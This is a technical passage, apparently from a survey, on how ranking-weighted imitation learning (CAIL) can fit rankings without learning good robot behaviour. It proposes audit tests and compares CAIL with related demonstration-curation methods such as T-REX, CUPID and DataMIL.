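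In CAIL, the discriminator minimizes the imitation loss and the policy maximizes the learned reward, so neither trains on the outer ranking loss or learns to exploit its flaws. Only the weight update lowers the outer loss, by changing how much each demonstration counts. In effect, the update selects data that makes the learned reward fit the rankings, whether or not the data is good. The policy then maximizes that reward, even in situations that no ranked demonstration covers. This can go wrong in at least five ways.

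### A reward that barely varies

CAIL's hinge loss is zero for any pair of demonstrations in the correct order whose scores differ by more than $\epsilon=0.00001$. Ten correctly ranked demonstrations with scores 0.00002 apart therefore have zero loss, although the best and the worst differ by only 0.00018. On Reacher with $\gamma=0.99$, an average difference of 0.000005 per step is enough to produce that 0.00018 gap.

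A reward with very small differences between actions gives the policy almost no guidance, because AIRL's bonus for randomness outweighs them. In a single choice between two actions whose $f$ differs by 0.0001, the optimal policy picks the better one 50.0025% of the time. For it to pick the better one 90% of the time, the difference would have to be about 2.2.

The loss can also fall without the order improving. The penalty for a reversed pair is the size of its gap, so dividing every reward by 100 divides the loss by 100. If ten scores are one point apart and fully reversed, the loss is 165. Dividing the rewards by 100 lowers it to 1.65, but all 45 pairs are still in the wrong order.

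Training on shuffled rankings exposes this problem and doesn't require the true reward. If tiny changes to the weights are enough to make the ranking loss small, the weights can fit a random order about as easily as the true one. The designer trains once with the true ranking and several times with random ones, then compares the outer losses and the shares of correctly ordered pairs. If the random orders fit equally well, a low loss is not evidence that the policy is good.

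### Longer recordings with higher scores

A learned reward that has the same value $c$ at every step gives a recording of $N$ steps the score

$$\eta'=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $c=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a 200-step recording scores 8.66 and a 1,000-step recording scores 10.00. Without discounting, the scores would be 20 and 100. The discounted gap of 1.34 is still far more than the hinge requires, and a constant of one millionth per step would be enough.

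In Ant, a fall ends the episode, and the longest episodes last 1,000 steps. If the ranked set consists of early falls and complete runs, a constant positive reward can rank every complete run above every early fall, because its total grows with episode length. It does this without measuring speed or direction, so a robot trained on that reward alone would only have to stay upright. The real reward in the Gym version of Ant includes one point for each upright step, so standing still for a whole episode earns about 1,000 points. That is slightly more than the worst source policy earned and far less than the best.

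On the arm tasks the constant could be negative, because a successful attempt ends when the bottle stands on the target. At −0.1 per step, a 200-step path scores −8.66 and a 400-step detour scores −9.82, so the shorter path correctly ranks higher. But a collision also ends the attempt, and a collision after 50 steps scores −3.95, better than either success. If the ranked set contains only successful attempts, the outer loss is zero even though the reward favours hitting the obstacle as soon as possible. Adding one quick collision to the set, ranked below the successes, would reveal the error.

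Such constants can arise without a programming mistake. Once $f$ converges, it is the log-probability of the recorded action. For continuous actions this is a log density, which can be positive or negative. Suppose the weighted policy on Ant adds independent Gaussian noise to its eight joint commands. With a standard deviation of 0.1, $f$ averages 7.07 per step, so a 1,000-step recording scores about 707 and a 200-step one 612. With a standard deviation of 0.3, $f$ averages −1.72, and the scores are −172 and −149. Whether long recordings rank higher or lower therefore depends on the amount of noise, which need not reflect quality.

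AIRL's training reward subtracts $\log\pi$, which cancels most of this constant once the policy matches the data. This partly protects the policy but not the weights. If length alone orders the ranked demonstrations correctly, the outer gradient vanishes before the weights have separated fast runs from slow ones.

The remedy is to test the learned reward on pairs of nearly equal length, such as two 1,000-step Ant runs at different speeds. Counting how many pairs length alone would order correctly also helps. If length orders 40 of 45 pairs correctly and the learned reward does no better, the reward may only be measuring length. Trimming the longer recording to match the shorter one is less reliable, because the rater ranked complete recordings, and the better recording may not be better in its first 200 steps.

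### Features that merely accompany quality

A reward can also order recordings correctly using a feature that usually accompanies good behaviour but doesn't cause it. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) with three simulated tasks: Reacher, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained an expert policy on the real reward and added varying amounts of random action to produce recordings of different quality. They then trained a neural network reward on 52,326 ranked pairs and tested it on pairs from 60 separate recordings. Finally, they trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

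| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded at maximizing it but performed poorly on the true reward. The learned reward gave this policy 45.0 points and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4, but their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. Poor policy training therefore does not explain the failures.

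The arm folded up and spun very fast. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy reached speeds far beyond those in the recordings. In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth. This distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

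CAIL's Reacher data might not produce the same error, because its poor demonstrations include the spinning arm, but no ranked set of demonstrations can rule out failures that nobody has recorded.

Tien and colleagues also varied the inputs and the labels. Performance on Reacher improved almost steadily as they removed joint angles and speeds, which the true reward did not use. Errors and other noise in the preferences made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5%. In the feeding task, hiding the state of the food from the reward network cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information harmed the learned reward more than the control of the arm.

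Whether a reward picks up the wrong feature can depend on chance. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks, including three where the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. The agent in the recordings goes straight to the goal and stops, so calm water predicts success, but stopping anywhere calms the water. On a version with lava, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five seeds. Returns varied this much because some runs learned the goal and others learned the false cue, so a single good run is weak evidence that a method is safe.

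Their own method selects the recordings whose ranking would most reduce the reward network's uncertainty. It raised the average on the lava task to 17.7 and lowered the standard deviation to 2.0. The overall evidence for the method is modest because it comes from five seeds, with p-values of up to 0.1.

More rankings of the same kind may not help. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards to favour a robot that handled the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. Accuracy was 98.0% on pairs similar to those in training and 54.0% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the reward had largely learned the colour. Standard methods improved only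 slightly as the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000.

Giving a reason for each preference, in this case that the cube is larger, helped more. When Hwang and colleagues trained on two tasks at once and included reasons, accuracy after the colour swap rose to 82.0%, or 70.7% with images. Two-task training without reasons reached 60.0% and 16.7%. The simulated rater always gave the correct reason, but a person might not.

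The problem also occurs outside robotics. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a language reward model was trained to find the odd item among foods of one category. It apparently learned to pick whatever was outside that category, and on other categories it often scored near the 20% expected from guessing.

More pairs from the same collection do not expose such errors, because the false cue predicts the ranking there too. A better test varies the suspected cue while holding quality fixed, as the colour swap did. When the designer does not know which cue to suspect, the best test cases come from the trained policy. A person ranks new trajectories from the policy together with some demonstrations, and the designer checks whether the learned reward agrees. This would have revealed the error on the Reacher task in the study by Tien and colleagues, because the learned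 reward scored a spinning arm far above one that reached the target.

After an initial round on recorded data, Pan and colleagues' method alternates between training the policy and refining the quality scores on the policy's own trajectories. This addresses the shift away from the recorded data, but a test still requires outside judgement of whether the new trajectories are good.

### Ranked demonstrations that are also training data

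In CAIL the ranked demonstrations are part of the imitation data, so the outer loss has no separate evaluation set. Increasing the weights on state-action pairs from the best-ranked demonstration is an easy way to lower this loss, because a training step on one of those pairs directly raises the demonstration's score. A step on an unranked pair affects that score only to the extent that the network generalizes from the unranked pair to the ranked ones.

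In the extreme case, the discriminator learns each demonstration separately, and only the weights of the ranked demonstrations change. The Reacher dataset has 200 demonstrations, 40 of them optimal, and the ranked set contains two from each source policy. Even if all the weight of the ten ranked demonstrations moves to the two optimal ones, the optimal demonstrations' share of the total weight rises only from 20% to 24%. The policy can therefore still imitate nearly the same mixture when the ranking is perfect.

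CAIL's returns on Reacher are too high for this extreme case to have occurred there, provided the improvement came from the weights. But a more flexible discriminator or more varied data could bring results on a new task closer to it. Zhang and colleagues mention five test trajectories per task, but they report returns and success rates rather than how well the learned reward ranks unseen trajectories.

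A valid check holds out whole demonstrations from both the imitation data and the ranking loss. Hiding some of the 45 pairs isn't enough, because the other pairs often imply their order. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. With five held-out demonstrations, a random order has a 1 in 120 chance of getting all ten pairs right. With ten, a random order gets 33 or more of the 45 pairs right less than 5% of the time.

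### Information left over from earlier weights

Because CAIL warm-starts its networks, they can retain information from earlier weights that the final weights no longer contain. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) found an example of this in dataset distillation, which compresses a dataset into a few artificial examples. The outer problem adjusts the examples so that a model trained on them performs well on the original data.

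They compressed 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits into one artificial image, with a label that could spread its weight over all ten digits. The model was a linear classifier. In another experiment, they used ten artificial images.

| How the classifier trained | Accuracy with one image | Accuracy with ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly with the images (warm start) | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| From scratch on the final images | 12.9% | 17.1% |
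| From scratch before every image update (cold start) | 30.7% | 89.1% |

A new classifier trained only on the final image and its label did little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The classifier in joint training had learned from a whole sequence, because the image and label kept changing and the label emphasized different digits at different times.

The classifier retains the effect of earlier examples because many parameter settings fit the same image. Suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 0. An early example requires only that the first be 1, and a later example requires only that the second be 1. Gradient steps change only what the current example requires, so joint training ends at $(1,1)$. Training from scratch on the later example ends at $(0,1)$, which doesn't fit the earlier one. If the inner problem had only one solution for each set of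 examples, training to convergence would give the same result from any starting point.

Vicol and colleagues list example weighting among the problems that commonly have many solutions at both the inner and outer levels. In CAIL, the weights might favour one group of demonstrations early in training and another group later. The discriminator could retain some of what it learned in each phase and order the ranked set correctly, even if training with the final weights alone would not produce that order.

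The effect is probably smaller than in distillation. CAIL's data consists of real demonstrations, so a new run with uninformative final weights would still be close to plain AIRL. New policy data also changes the discriminator's task in every iteration and can overwrite what it learned earlier. Vicol and colleagues cite an earlier study of hyperparameter tuning in which retraining from scratch gave better results than joint training.

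Training a new discriminator and policy with the final demonstration weights frozen tests whether those weights hold the ranking information. If the new discriminator orders the ranked set much worse than the old one, some of that information was in the old network's parameters. If the new policy performs as well as the jointly trained one, the final weights are enough to train a policy of that quality. The designer should also compare both policies with one trained using equal weights, because all three may perform alike if the weights never mattered.

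The length of the new run affects the comparison. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues, 2023) studies models trained with a fixed number of inner steps. For a linear inner problem and a quadratic outer loss, it proves that changing the number of steps after training cannot lower the training loss if the outer variables have enough freedom, because those variables have adapted to the original number.

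CAIL's weights may adapt to short inner training in a similar way. If so, a drop in performance after retraining to convergence could come from the different number of steps rather than from lost memory. It is therefore best to retrain first for as many iterations as the joint run, and only then for longer. If performance drops, another run can replay the recorded sequence of weights. If performance then recovers, that would suggest that the benefit comes from the sequence.

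### How much the imitation loss prevents

CAIL's discriminator also has to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. This answers some of these concerns well, because it limits the forms the learned reward can take to fit the ranking.

The imitation loss pushes a nearly constant reward away from a constant, which gives the policy a useful signal. For example, suppose the weighted demonstrations choose the better of two actions 90% of the time, while the policy chooses each half the time. The lowest possible discriminator loss is 1.386 if $f$ is the same for both actions, but 1.183 with the best $f$, which differs by 2.2 between them.

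The imitation loss also counters failures like the spinning arm. Tien and colleagues froze the reward before they trained the policy. CAIL's discriminator keeps receiving new policy data, so if the arm spins faster than in any demonstration, the discriminator can learn to detect this and lower the reward. CAIL's large lead over T-REX on Ant fits this explanation, because T-REX has no imitation loss.

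A discriminator is not a complete safeguard, though. In an additional experiment, Tien and colleagues used one to estimate how far the policy had moved from the training data, and penalized the policy for that distance. The policies became worse because they could exploit errors in the penalty as well. This shows that a policy can exploit an imperfect discriminator, but the result does not transfer directly to CAIL, because their objective still included the learned reward, while CAIL's policy trains entirely on the discriminator's output.

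The reply is least convincing about the choice of demonstrations. Imitation can succeed completely for any weights that describe a possible policy, so the imitation loss does not favor good weights over bad ones. With one weight per demonstrator, a perfectly trained policy has a return between the returns of the worst and best demonstrators. The arm policy that still collides in 32% of its attempts satisfies both the imitation loss and the ranking loss.

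Imitation can also depend on accidental cues. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which fails once someone moves the bowl. Until then, its actions are correct and any imitation loss is the same whichever cue it uses.

### Evidence from CAIL itself

None of these five problems has been documented in CAIL, and a search for direct tests published in 2025 or 2026 found none. The type of evidence differs for each problem.

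| Problem | What is known about CAIL | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant reward | The loss formula allows tiny gaps at no cost | That gaps this small occur in training |
| Episode length | Lengths can vary on Ant and the arm tasks | That length influences the learned order |
| Accompanying features | No direct evidence | That failures of other preference methods carry over |
| No separate evaluation set | The ranked demonstrations are also imitation data | That their order does not extend to new recordings |
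| Leftover information | Training uses warm starts | That the final weights alone would do worse |

The published returns are evidence against serious gaming of the ranking loss in the original experiments. If the learned reward were unrelated to the true one, CAIL would be unlikely to come so close to the best demonstrations on Reacher in ten runs. The evidence from Ant is weaker, because CAIL's policy stayed well below the best policy there. Trajectory length might have contributed to that gap, but lengths also vary on the arm tasks, where CAIL did much better. Outer-loss values would help settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues report only the returns.

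### An audit of a trained policy

The tests for the five problems can form a single audit. Before training, the designer sets aside about ten demonstrations that cover the main types of behaviour, including failures, with at least some of similar length. A rater ranks these demonstrations, and neither loss uses them. The program saves the final weights and, if storage allows, the weights throughout training.

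| Test | Result that counts as passing | What passing shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | At least 33 of 45 in the right order | The learned order extends to new recordings | It may rest on length or another cue |
| Length-matched pairs | Clearly more than half in the right order | The reward measures more than length | It may rest on another cue |
| Shuffled rankings | Random orders fit worse than the true one | A low loss depends on the order being right | The reward may fail on the policy's behaviour |
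| Retraining with frozen weights | As good as joint training and better than equal weights | The final weights carry the benefit | Both runs may rely on the same false cue |
| Fresh rankings of the policy's trajectories | The rater prefers them to those of an equal-weights policy, and the learned reward agrees | The policy is better in the situations tested | Rare failures and new situations |

The tests on held-out and length-matched pairs only require scoring existing recordings, so they can come first. Shuffling the rankings and retraining requires new runs, which is practical on Reacher. On the real arm, a run took about 39 hours, so retraining on five shuffled rankings would take more than eight days. Collecting fresh rankings requires only a few attempts by the trained policy and a little of the rater's time.

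For the fresh rankings, both policies should start from the same situations, and the rater should not know which policy produced which trajectory. If the two policies are equally good, each has about a 1% chance of winning at least nine of ten comparisons. Adding a few demonstrations of known quality shows whether the better policy is also good enough. If the designer later uses these rankings for training, the next audit needs new rankings.

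If there is time for only one test, fresh rankings are the one to keep. The arm policy that collides in 32% of its attempts would pass the held-out test, because its learned reward ranks short paths above detours and detours above collisions. It would also pass retraining with frozen weights. But ten attempts would have a 98% chance of including at least one collision. For a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts, that chance is less than 10%, so a task with rare but dangerous failures needs many more attempts or starting situations chosen to provoke them.

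## Choosing between learned weights and other uses of the same feedback

A person who can give about 25 judgements can use them in several ways. CAIL would use them to rank ten recordings and learn weights from the ranking. T-REX would fit a reward to the same ranking and ignore the unranked data. CUPID, a newer method, would run an already trained policy 25 times, have the person mark which attempts succeeded, and trace the outcomes back to individual demonstrations. The choice depends mostly on what else is available, such as a simulator, a robot that can safely fail, or a few demonstrations known to be good.

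### Fitting a reward first

T-REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, learns from the rankings and trains the policy in separate stages, while CAIL does both together. T-REX first trains a reward network on the ranked recordings with the logistic loss, so that the better recording of each pair gets the higher total reward. It then freezes the network and trains a policy on its reward by trial and error. The recordings need to include only states, not actions.

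Because the policy maximizes a reward instead of copying data, it can outperform every demonstrator. Brown and colleagues report returns often more than twice those of the best demonstration on Atari games and simulated locomotion. CAIL, by contrast, can only use its weights to select among recorded actions. But a frozen reward isn't updated when the policy finds behaviour that no recording covers, as with the spinning arm on Reacher.

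Better demonstrators do not guarantee a better reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct datasets in which the demonstrators come as close to optimal as desired, yet under a T-REX-style reward the optimal policy still scores lower than another policy by a fixed amount. This is a worst-case result for small, finite problems. Rankings also provide no strict preference between two demonstrators who are equally good overall but good at different parts of a task. Their alternative keeps only the rewards consistent with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best return, but someone has to supply a number for each limit.

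### Demonstrations and rankings in one reward

Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, train one reward on both kinds of data. Every comparison becomes a ranked pair of behaviours, and the reward network learns to output 0 on the worse one and a chosen value $k$ on the better one:

$$L_k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{worse}}\big[R(s,a)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{better}}\big[(R(s,a)-k)^2\big].$$

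In each round, the policy runs in the environment and the algorithm adds a pair that ranks the policy's behavior below the expert's. The reward network then fits all the pairs, and the policy trains on the new reward. The same loss can also include human rankings of recordings. AIRL, GAIL and T-REX are versions of this method: AIRL and GAIL use only the policy-expert pair and a different loss, while T-REX uses only pairs of ranked recordings and the logistic loss.

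When training uses only the policy-expert pair, the reward that minimizes $L_k$ is $k$ times the output of an ideal GAIL discriminator. This reward therefore equals $k/2$ everywhere once the policy matches the expert. Adding rankings of other recordings preserves some differences in the reward after that point.

But the fixed targets can produce evenly spaced rewards even when the true returns are unevenly spaced, a problem 2IWIL also had with rankings. Suppose the loss includes all three pairs from the arm example and the recordings share no states. The short path wins both its comparisons, so its reward is $k$. The collision loses both, so its reward is 0. The detour wins one and loses one, so its best-fitting reward is $k/2$, although its true return is close to that of the short path. A full ranking of any length gives evenly spaced rewards in the same way.

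The method comes with a guarantee on the return of the final policy $\hat\pi$ relative to the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

$$\big|J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\big|\le\frac{4R_E}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\epsilon_\pi+4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_r}}{k}}.$$

Here $R_E$ and $R_{\max}$ are the largest true and learned rewards per step, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy's shortfall on the learned reward, and $\epsilon_r$ measures the reward network's error on new data. Unlike CAIL's theorems, this one is about true return, but its bound is loose. The gap cannot exceed $R_E/(1-\gamma)$, so with $k=R_{\max}=1$ and a perfectly trained policy, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_r$ is below about 0.00024.

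Sikchi and colleagues' method needed fewer environment steps than earlier methods on several simulated locomotion tasks. It also learned to reorient a pen with a simulated hand from a few recordings that contained no actions, which none of the earlier observation-only methods they tested could do. These results used expert recordings. With mixed data, the top-ranked demonstration would have to stand in for the expert, and the guarantee would be relative to that demonstration.

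PAIL (preference aided imitation learning) is closer to CAIL. According to Pan and colleagues, it learns a reward from pairwise human preferences, uses that reward to reweight the demonstrations, and adds high-quality trajectories from the learner. The weights come directly from the learned reward, so PAIL doesn't require a hypergradient. The learner's trajectories can also supply behaviour that the demonstrations lack. But an error in the reward affects both the weights and the choice of new trajectories.

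### Using the demonstrators' identities

LEOS-IL, the 2026 method of Pan and colleagues, requires labels showing who recorded each demonstration, but no ranking. A network learns to predict the demonstrator from a state-action pair, and the method converts this prediction into the probability that the pair is optimal.

Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, and 90% of the first one's pairs are optimal but only 30% of the second's. An optimal pair then comes from the first demonstrator with probability 0.9/1.2, or 75%, and a poor pair with probability 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. If $f$ is the probability that a given pair is optimal,

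$$\Pr(\text{first demonstrator}\mid s,a)=0.125+0.625\,f.$$

A prediction of 50% therefore means $f=0.6$. The method is not given the figures of 90% and 30% in advance, so it starts from random guesses and alternates between fitting the network and re-estimating each demonstrator's expertise. If the estimates are nearly equal, it starts again.

The demonstrators can all be poor, as long as their expertise differs. With expertise of 15% and 5%, an optimal pair comes from the better demonstrator 75% of the time, compared with 47% for a poor pair. An expert still has to judge at least one pair to determine which group is good.

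A second stage trains the policy on these scores in the environment. Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks in two settings, one with demonstrators' expertise between 10% and 90% and the other with it between 5% and 15%. In both settings it outperformed the baselines and came close to methods trained only on the optimal part of the data.

The method assumes that all demonstrators mix the same optimal behaviour with the same poor behaviour, in different proportions. If one operator always passes the obstacle on the left and another on the right, the network can identify them by style, and the conversion would incorrectly treat their difference in style as a difference in skill.

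### Judging the policy instead of the recordings

The methods above learn from judgements about demonstrations or demonstrators. Another approach trains a policy on all the demonstrations, observes its behaviour, and then tries to determine which demonstrations were responsible for it.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, filter demonstrations with a classifier. Their method, Demo-SCORE, runs versions of the policy from several points in training and labels each attempt as a success or failure. A small network learns to distinguish states in successful attempts from states in failed ones. The method then discards demonstrations whose states look too much like failures and trains on the rest. Fewer than 100 attempts can be enough, and success rates rose by 15 to 35 percentage points. However, the classifier needs examples of both outcomes,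 and it detects only resemblance to failures, so it can discard demonstrations that did not cause any.

CUPID, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, introduced, estimates the causal effect. It trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ by behavioural cloning and then asks how the expected return $J$ would change if one demonstration $\xi$ counted slightly more in training. The answer is the influence

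$$\Psi(\xi)=-\nabla_\theta J^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi),$$

where $\ell(\xi)$ is the cloning loss on the demonstration and $H$ is the Hessian of the total cloning loss.

The gradient of $J$ is unknown because the environment isn't differentiable. CUPID uses the standard policy gradient formula to estimate it from attempts. For each action in an attempt, it calculates how much a demonstration made that action more likely. It adds these amounts for successful attempts, subtracts them for failed ones, and averages over attempts to get the demonstration's score. It then keeps the highest-scoring demonstrations and trains a policy on them.

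### An influence score is a hypergradient

The influence formula is the exact hypergradient from bilevel optimization in a different notation. Give each of $n$ demonstrations a weight $\beta_i$, use the cloning loss as the inner loss, and let the outer loss be $-J$. The gradient of demonstration $i$'s term in the average inner loss is $\nabla\ell(\xi_i)/n$, so the exact hypergradient formula gives

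$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\beta_i}\bigg|_{\beta=1}=-\nabla_\theta J^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi_i)}{n}=\frac{\Psi(\xi_i)}{n}.$$

CUPID therefore calculates the direction in which an exact bilevel method would first move the weights from equal values. It stops there and uses that direction to choose which demonstrations to keep. Its scores equal the hypergradient when the policy is fully trained and the Hessian is invertible. In practice, CUPID approximates the Hessian and estimates the return from a few attempts, so its scores are approximate.

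CAIL's first weight update also starts from equal weights, but it accounts for the effect of only one training step and uses a discriminator that has barely been trained. CUPID is applied after training has finished, which avoids the short-horizon bias. It also trains a policy on its final selection, so no useful information can remain only in networks that adapted to earlier weights.

A single hypergradient describes only the effect of small weight changes, but removing a demonstration is a large change. Suppose four demonstrations, each with weight 1, place the gripper 3, 3, −1 and −1 cm from the ideal position. A policy cloned with squared error learns their weighted average of 1 cm, and its return is minus the squared error. The derivative of the return with respect to the weight of each 3 cm demonstration is −1, so the linear estimate predicts that removing either one raises the return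 by 1.

| Choice of data | Gripper error (cm) | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove one 3 cm demonstration | 0.33 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Remove both | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Weights 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing both gains nothing, although the estimate predicts a return above the maximum of 0. A bilevel method that recalculates the hypergradient after every small change can find the weights in the last row. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection ignores interactions between demonstrations, and that this matters more when the selected set is large.

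### Robot results for CUPID

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID with diffusion policies on three simulated tasks and three tasks on a real Franka arm. Every demonstration in their datasets completes the task, so the poor ones are clumsy or fragile successes rather than collisions.

In one real task, the arm had to take a book from a shelf, and the background colour predicted the right motion in most demonstrations. The policy trained on the base dataset succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. After CUPID removed half the demonstrations, success rose to 84%. Two equally good policies would differ this much less than 1% of the time, although that figure leaves out variation between training runs. On a rope-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, success improved by 38% on average.

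The third task was to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding, but the researchers had changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The base policy failed every time. With CUPID's selection, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

The influence formula doesn't explain this last result. If a policy always fails, small changes to it don't change the return, so the gradient of $J$ and every exact influence score are zero. CUPID's estimate was nonzero because it used a limited sample of attempts, and probably also because diffusion policies require an approximate likelihood. In effect, it penalized demonstrations that encouraged whatever the policy was doing, which helped here because the only other strategy in the data worked.

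Even an error-free ranking of demonstrations by quality may not lead to the best weights, because the demonstration a rater prefers isn't always the one a policy learns most from. In the simulated tasks, one rival method selected demonstrations with higher human quality labels than those CUPID selected, yet CUPID's policies were as good or better. A variant of CUPID that also penalizes erratic demonstrations beat selection by the true quality labels in three of five comparisons.

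Curation does not always help. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, while on another about 15% of the data was enough.

### Selecting data without new attempts

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of selecting useful data for one task from a large collection about other tasks. Its ideal outer signal is also the policy's success rate, but measuring that would take too many robot attempts. By default, it instead uses the imitation loss on a small set of good demonstrations of the target task, between 5 and 40 in the experiments. On four simulated tasks, selecting data by this loss led to only slightly lower success than selecting by measured success.

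DataMIL scores data in two ways. The first trains 10,000 small policies on random subsets and uses linear regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributes. The second differentiates through training. In principle it calculates the hypergradient at equal weights, as CUPID does, but in practice it repeats the calculation 20 or 30 times while moving data in and out of the training set, averages the results, and differentiates through only the last 100 training steps. This second method is therefore between a single influence score and full bilevel training.

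On real robots, DataMIL's average success rate was 61%, compared with 40% for the best baseline. Each of the four settings involved only 14 to 39 attempts and one training run per method, and in one of them a baseline that matches images beat DataMIL. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, DataMIL's lead was small (37.8% against 36.4%).

In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, a rival group (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later reran DataMIL in five settings and found that it scored within about 1.2 points of random selection in each. On LIBERO, DataMIL scored 30.8% and random selection 30.9%. Unlike in the original test, each method made one selection for all ten target tasks together, which may hide the advantage of choosing data for a specific task. The rerun still suggests that DataMIL's benefit depends on the setup.

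Two methods that need less computation use the same dot product as CAIL's one-step rule. RoboDrop (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each sample by comparing the direction of its gradient with that of clean demonstrations in similar situations, in a single pass through the data. On real robots, filtering by this score raised average success from 35% to 67.5%. PICKER (Jeong and colleagues) uses no gradients. It favours a demonstration if a pretrained policy makes errors on it in the same direction as on the target task, in states that the policy represents similarly. On LIBERO, PICKER reached 35.3% and RoboDrop 33.4%. Both need a few good target demonstrations, and PICKER also needs a suitable pretrained policy.

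### Computing time and robot time

Zhang and colleagues report that one CAIL run took an average of 1,291 seconds (about 22 minutes) on Reacher, 17,140 seconds (about 5 hours) on Ant and 141,699 seconds (about 39 hours) on the real arm. They give 44.731 seconds for the simulated arm, which is almost certainly a misprint for 44,731 (about 12 hours), since training would otherwise have been 29 times as fast as on Reacher. They do not say how much of the 39 hours the real arm spent moving.

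CUPID used 25 attempts on the real arm and 100 in simulation. If an attempt and the reset after it take two minutes, 25 attempts take 50 minutes of robot time. Many designers would make these attempts anyway to evaluate the policy. The scores only need to be accurate enough to rank the demonstrations, and on the hardest simulated task, reaching that accuracy took 50 to 100 attempts. Calculating the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the designer then has to train again on the selected demonstrations.

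DataMIL requires no robot time during selection, but it needs a lot of computation. Its gradient-based version takes three to five times as long as ordinary training. For a collection of 300,000 robot trajectories, this took three to four days on four A100 processors. In the rerun on LIBERO, selection took 505 minutes per task on one graphics card, compared with 2 minutes for PICKER and 21 for RoboDrop.

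### The options side by side

| Method | Feedback required | Environment interaction | What the feedback scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | A ranking of about ten demonstrations | Throughout training | Old recordings, through the learned reward | A correct ranking does not imply a good policy |
| T-REX | Rankings, preferably many | While training the policy | Old recordings | The policy can exploit a frozen reward |
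| Ranking game | Expert recordings, optionally rankings | Throughout training | Recordings and the current policy | Fixed targets space ranked behaviours evenly |
| PAIL | Pairwise preferences | To collect learner trajectories | Trajectories, through a learned reward | Reward errors carry over to the weights |
| LEOS-IL | Demonstrator identities and at least one expert answer | In the second stage | State-action pairs | Can confuse style with skill |
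| Demo-SCORE | Success labels, often under 100 | Attempts by the first policy | States in the policy's attempts | Needs both successes and failures |
| CUPID | Success labels for 25 to 100 attempts | Attempts by the first policy | The policy's own behaviour | Noisy scores that ignore interactions |
| DataMIL | 5 to 40 good target demonstrations | None during selection | Imitation loss on those demonstrations | Heavy computation and mixed results |

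### Which method to try

No published experiment appears to compare CAIL with the ranking game, PAIL, LEOS-IL, CUPID or DataMIL. Jeong and colleagues come closest to a neutral comparison of the newer methods, but they leave out CAIL, T-REX and CUPID, and they are testing their own method.

CAIL and CUPID would be simple to compare fairly on one dataset, because ranking ten demonstrations takes about as many human judgements as giving 25 success labels. The comparison would need plain AIRL and plain behavioural cloning as baselines, because CAIL and CUPID imitate in different ways.

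Until such a test exists, the following rules rest on each method's separate results.

- Start with plain imitation on all the data and, if a ranking exists, on the top-ranked demonstrations alone. CUPID's simulated tasks include one where removing almost anything did harm, so a more complicated method has to beat this baseline first.
- If the demonstrations mostly succeed and the robot can safely fail a few dozen times, try CUPID. Its gains on the real arm were large, and its feedback measures what the policy does. If the first policy fails every time, treat its scores as a guess.
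- If new attempts are too dangerous or expensive but a few good demonstrations exist, try RoboDrop or PICKER before DataMIL. They did better on LIBERO and took far less time. ILMAR is another option when one complete expert trajectory is available.
- If many people recorded the data and their skill clearly varies, LEOS-IL needs the least human feedback. Its evidence so far comes from simulated control tasks with artificially mixed data.
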